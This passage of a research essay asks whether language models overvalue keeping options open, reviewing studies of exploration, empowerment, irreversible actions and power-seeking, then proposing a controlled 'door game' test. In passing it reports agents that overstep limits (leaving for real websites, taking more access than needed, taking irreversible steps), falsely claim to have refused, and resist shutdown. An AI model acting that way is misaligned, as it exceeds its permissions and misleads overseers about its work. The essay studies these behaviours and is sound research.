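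Later text in a conversation tends to agree with earlier text, which could explain why the ratings moved at all but doesn't readily explain why they moved further after an offer of choice. Lehr and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o has something that functions like a human sense of self. A more modest explanation is that people in human writing often stand by what they chose, and the model reproduces that pattern. The model didn't have to give up anything to choose, so the experiment can't show whether it would.

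### Objects and passwords that open up more options

Brändle and colleagues found that players of *Little Alchemy 2* favour objects that can produce many others. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) gave four language models 500 attempts each at the same game and compared them with the 29,493 human players.

| Player | Average number of objects found in 500 attempts |
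|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1, smaller version | 9 |
| LLaMA 3.1, larger version | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| People | 42 |
| o1 | 177 |

Pan and colleagues then tried to predict a player's choice of objects from each object's uncertainty (how seldom the player had used it) and empowerment (how many further objects it could lead to). GPT-4o and both LLaMA models gave empowerment almost no weight, while o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, gave it more weight than people did. More randomness made the other models try unfamiliar objects but did not make them favour objects that could lead to many others. With hints about strategy, GPT-4o reached only 43 objects, which was not a reliable improvement. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, came close to the human score.

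Pan and colleagues infer that the larger LLaMA model chooses before it has taken empowerment into account. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and in this one the signals that best predicted its choice appeared in the first layer, while those for empowerment were clearest in the 72nd. The inference is doubtful, because a model produces its answer only after the last layer. Disabling the empowerment signal made the model give versatile objects even less weight, so the signal did have some influence.

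As with the human players, o1's high empowerment weights don't show a preference for having options, since versatile objects also serve the game's goal. The game's recipes may also have been in o1's training data, which would have raised its score and made its choices look more farsighted than they were.

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measure how much influence an agent actually exerts. Their version of empowerment is the number of bits each action reveals about what happens later, estimated from the agent's own behavior rather than from the best possible mix of actions. In a grid world, empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits when they removed the instruction to reason step by step. On three of four simulated websites, agents with more empowerment also tended to earn more reward.

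The researchers also hid the username and password that an agent needed to manage an online shop. GPT-4o found them and logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.094, which is negative because of estimation error. Logging in gave the agent many more options, but its tasks required it, so the agent did not give up more for those options than the tasks justified.

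An agent can also score well on empowerment by straying from its task. The model Qwen2.5 had high empowerment on a simulated copy of Reddit partly because it left for real websites in 40% of its attempts. Song and colleagues also point out that more options are not always more useful, since one strong job offer can help more in a salary negotiation than several poor ones. Their measure captures how much an agent influences what happens next, but not what it would give up to keep that influence.

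### Irreversible steps and spare resources

An agent can also keep its options open by avoiding steps it can't undo. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into four classes: those that change nothing (such as reading a file), those the agent can reverse exactly (renaming a file), those it can make up for only at a cost (making a booking that has a cancellation fee), and those it can't repair (sending an email). If the user changes her mind halfway through, only the last two kinds leave a loss. An agent that postpones them may therefore gain real option value, like the landowner who waits before developing.

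This is a theory of what agents should do, and they don't always do it. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents recognize when not to act, describes agents that took an irreversible step instead of keeping their options open, then falsely claimed to have refused.

Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, looked for agents that take more than they need. Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, administered a Linux computer in 2,800 tasks overall. The researchers defined the minimum access and resources for each task and had another language model flag anything beyond it, along with other signs of power-seeking. It flagged 51 tasks (1.8%), and human reviewers agreed with 40 of the flags. After correction, the rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which often began the next task unprompted, apparently out of confusion.

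Taking unnecessary resources was only one of the five categories, with an average score of 0.87%. The flags were also concentrated in difficult work, appearing in 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. An agent that is stuck may take whatever might help, which is different from collecting options for later. The true rate could be higher, because people reviewed only a sample of the tasks that the judging model had passed. But the agents gave up little or nothing to get extra access, so even a high rate would not show how much they would give up for it. Some models resist shutdown, but this is weak evidence that they prefer to keep options open, because a model may simply be trying to finish its task or may not treat the order as genuine.

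### The argument from animals

None of these experiments measures how much a model would give up to keep an option, but there is an indirect argument that models might give up too much. Evolution favored animals whose behavior helped them survive and reproduce, and reward training strengthens whatever a model did before it earned a reward. Both select behavior by its results, regardless of why it worked. Calculating an option's value takes time and information, while a rule such as "keep options open" is easy to follow and often does nearly as well. Either process could produce the rule, and a learner that has it may go on following it even when an option is not worth what the learner gives up to keep it.

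Suppose an agent learns to copy every file before editing it. Each copy takes one step, and one time in ten it saves 30 steps of repair, so copying saves a net two steps per edit on average. If the agent later works on a system that makes its own backups, each copy wastes a step. The key-hoarding agent had a leftover habit of this kind.

Schubert and colleagues trained small networks on slot-machine tasks using only rewards, with no human writing. Like people, the networks learned more from good outcomes than from bad ones, but only after their own choices. Reward training can therefore produce a human bias about choice without human examples. However, the networks earned more than people did, and the bias was probably a sensible strategy in those tasks, so the experiment doesn't show that it would persist once it stopped being useful.

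The weaknesses of the animal evidence also weaken the argument. If pigeons evolved a rule favouring options, it was a weak rule that rarely led them to give up food and had exceptions for tempting options.

### Why models may differ

A language model could keep too many options open just by copying people. Human writing contains plenty of advice to keep options open, and many accounts of people who followed it and ended up worse off. If so, experiments on people would predict a model's behavior better than experiments on pigeons would, and the similarity between evolution and reward training would matter little.

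Training can also work against the habit. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) describes models trained on bandit tasks, some on examples of expert play and others with rewards, and reports an emerging bias toward exploiting whatever already looks best. Developers can also penalize a model for wasted steps, but this discourages only steps that were wasteful during training. The agent that copies files would have kept its habit under such a penalty, because the copies saved steps overall.

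Animals may also keep options because they dislike losing options or control, but nothing shows that language models share such feelings. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) contrasts human brains, shaped by the pressures of survival and reproduction, with language models, shaped by text prediction. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, likewise warn that measures designed for animals may not capture the same states in AI systems. This is a good objection to predicting that models will feel a loss when an option closes, but a weaker one to the argument from selection, which requires only that models have a habit of keeping options open.

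The argument from animals is therefore a reason to test language models, but a poor basis for predicting what they will do. If anything, the bandit results suggest that many models keep too few options open.

### A door game for language models

Tagliabue and Dung have already charged models for access. They let three Claude models explore four rooms of messages, then asked 20 coins for entry to the room with a model's favourite topics and 2 to 10 coins for the others. Each model received 200 coins, enough for ten visits to the dearest room, so paying may not have been much of a sacrifice. A door game could instead charge in the points that the model has to maximize:

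1. The model has 100 steps and three options with meaningless names, such as KV, RO and TD. The prompt mentions no doors, because the model may have read about Shin and Ariely's game and the behavior they considered rational.
2. The instructions state that every option always pays 10 points per step and that the goal is the highest total.
3. Options are permanent in one version. In another, an option vanishes after 15 steps without use. In a third, it vanishes but the model can bring it back free, paying only the usual price of a switch.
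4. Switching takes no extra step but costs 0, 1, 5, 10 or 50 points, depending on the run.

Since the payoffs are equal and certain, the option value is zero, and any points spent on switching are overpayment. Staying with one option earns 1,000 points. Keeping all three until the end takes about 14 switches, which would use up 14 points at the lowest charge of 1 point per switch, 140 at a charge of 10 and 700 at a charge of 50.

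The researchers would need to vary the names and order of the options between runs. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), which covers 30 models, found that several families often changed their answer when the same two options appeared in the opposite order, so those answers did not express a preference. The prompt should also avoid recommending or highlighting any option, since *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep et al., 2026) studied how such cues affect agents' choices. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) found that 20 models making risky choices fell into two groups, reasoning models and conversational models, so the test should include both. Negative payoffs can make models explore more, so a visible charge might itself cause switching, and a fair test would compare vanishing and permanent options at the same price.

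A model that never switches might just be rigid, as many were in the bandit tasks. To check, the researchers could add a game in which one option gives no points until step 51 and 20 points per step after that. If switching were free, three one-step visits would keep the option available at a loss of 30 points, and it would later earn the model an extra 500. If a model lets this option disappear, its failure to save worthless ones is weak evidence about its preferences.

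In the table, extra switching means how much more often a model switches when options can vanish than when they are permanent.

| Extra switching | What it would indicate |
|---|---|
| appears when the prompt describes doors or careers, but not with neutral names | imitation of people |
| stops once the prompt gives the total for staying and the total for switching | a planning error |
| continues under any names after the model has correctly stated the cost, and falls gradually as the price rises | an intrinsic value |

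Letting the model restore lost options for free, as in Shin and Ariely's fourth experiment, would help show whether it switches to protect its access to an option or to avoid the option's disappearance. If the extra switching stays the same even when each switch deducts 50 points, the model is more likely following a fixed habit than weighing the value of open options against its earnings.

Neutral names can't fully rule out imitation, because a model might have learned the human pattern in a form that doesn't depend on particular words. Developers could check this by running the game on the same model before and after reward training. Extra switching before the training must come from text, while extra switching that appears only afterwards would point to the rewards. A preference for keeping options could also be both imitated and intrinsic. A model could have copied it from people and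 still give up a known amount of reward to keep options under any names, just as a person can learn from her parents to value choice and come to value it for its own sake.
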